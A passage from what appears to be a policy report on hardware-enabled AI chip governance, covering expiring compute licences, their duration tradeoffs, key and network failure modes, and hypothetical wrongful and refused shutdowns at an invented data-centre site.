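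An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. The design is meant to resist a secret billion-dollar smuggling project, and ideally a government.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes licences as temporary passwords that each allow a set amount of work. When a licence runs out, the chip could continue at reduced capacity instead of stopping completely. In one scheme, expired chips would fall to 1% of their normal performance, which would leave the invented site with the equivalent of 100 accelerators. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body renew the licences, which would let it pause AI development by withholding them. People could renew the licences of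 chips that have no network connection.

None of this would affect accelerators already in use unless their owners installed new firmware. An earlier paper by Petrie, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), suggested that a firmware version might be ready within a year for chips with certain common security features, though it would be less well protected against physical attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that developing new chips with such mechanisms could take 18 months to four years, and that it could take another four years for enough of them to reach data centres.

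#### How long a licence should last

A short licence stops a cheat quickly, but it also stops an honest site soon after the site loses contact with the authoriser. Suppose each accelerator at the invented site has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, runs at 40% utilisation and has just received a full allowance.

| Allowance, in days of work at peak speed | How long the site can run without renewal | Operations possible after the authoriser refuses |
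|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.5 days | 0.9 × 10^24 |
| 7 days | 17.5 days | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| 30 days | 75 days | 25.9 × 10^24 |

With the 30-day allowance, a tenant could start and finish a training run above the EU's threshold after the refusal. The seven-day allowance would stop the run at about 60% of the threshold, unless the tenant had done part of it earlier. It would still let an honest site keep running for more than two weeks without a connection.

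#### How licences can fail

An attacker who destroyed every copy of the authoriser's key would permanently disable all the chips that depended on it. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in several places. An attacker who copied the key could issue unlimited licences, and nobody could change the matching public key, which is wired into the chips' circuits. Petrie would limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

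Choosing how many signatures a licence needs is a political problem. If countries A, B and C all had to approve every licence for the invented site, any one of them could shut it down by refusing. If two signatures were enough, no single country could do so, but two allied countries could keep licensing the site after the third had caught it cheating. The designers would also have to decide what happens if a signatory does not reply.

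Network failures could stop honest users from using the chips. Licences that last for days would help, and Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying the messages on storage devices as backups. Power cuts could make this worse, because the design resets a chip's allowance to zero whenever it starts up. If the network was still down when the power returned, the chips would stay idle, even if they had a month's allowance before the power cut.

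Operators of air-gapped sites have a different objection, which is that renewals could be used to leak data. Each renewal sends out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, apparently for each chip, or roughly 100 megabytes for the whole hypothetical site. Encrypted data also look random, so a security officer could not easily tell whether someone had hidden a message among the numbers. With one renewal a day, leaking a one-terabyte model would take 27 years, but an encryption key or a short document would easily fit in a single renewal.

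### A wrongful shutdown at the invented site

Suppose the site's accelerators stop working if they fail a nightly location check. One night a damaged cable forces traffic onto a longer route, and every reply to the nearby landmark takes 40 ms instead of 0.8 ms. All 10,000 accelerators fail the check and stop, although no server has moved.

Recent rental prices give a rough idea of what a stoppage would cost. According to robonomics, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs. *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally* reports that another SpaceX contract originally set a price of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000. At those rates, 10,000 accelerators would cost $1.3–2.8 million a day, so a three-day stoppage would waste about $4–8 million in rent. The tenant would also lose any training since its last saved copy, and its own customers might leave.

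A grace period would avoid most of this loss. The provider could keep the machines running for 72 hours after a failed check while an auditor directed a video walkthrough and inspected a few racks. If the host was cheating, it could perform about 10^24 operations in that time, a tenth of the EU threshold. That risk is small compared with the loss from stopping an honest site every time a cable breaks.

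The contract should also name someone who can reverse a shutdown at any hour, and set compensation at no less than the daily rent. If country A's government ordered the shutdown, the provider might be able to claim that the order excused it from paying. The tenant should settle this before signing, because it would probably struggle to sue a foreign government.

### A refused shutdown

Suppose a Shanghai company does buy the tenant, and country A orders the provider to cut the tenant's access. Country B considers the order unlawful and tells the host to keep the site running. The provider suspends the accounts, but the host disconnects the provider's network link and tries to restore access locally.

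Under the provider-run model, the servers might stop accepting new work once they lost contact with the control plane. Whether existing work would continue depends on the design, and the provider should test this before delivery. At an air-gapped site, or after an outright sale, the provider would have no accounts to suspend. The tenant could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in the next year, more than 12 times the EU threshold. A ban on spare parts would remove only about 45 accelerators in that time.

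Expiring licences would change the outcome, because the site would use up a seven-day allowance in 17.5 days at its usual pace. Country B would see this as proof that country A could switch off computers on B's territory, and might refuse to admit such chips in future. A host that expected a dispute could also insist on chips without the mechanism while it could still buy them.

Without licences, the provider could sue for its machines, stop future deliveries and ask country A's government to restrict the host's purchases. The provider might wait years to recover the servers, which would have cost up to $720 million. A deposit would give it something to claim sooner. Reuters reported that Anthropic paid cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026, in connection with Broadcom's loan. The provider at the invented site could ask the tenant for a similar deposit, held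 in a bank outside country B and released to the provider if the host blocks a lawful suspension.
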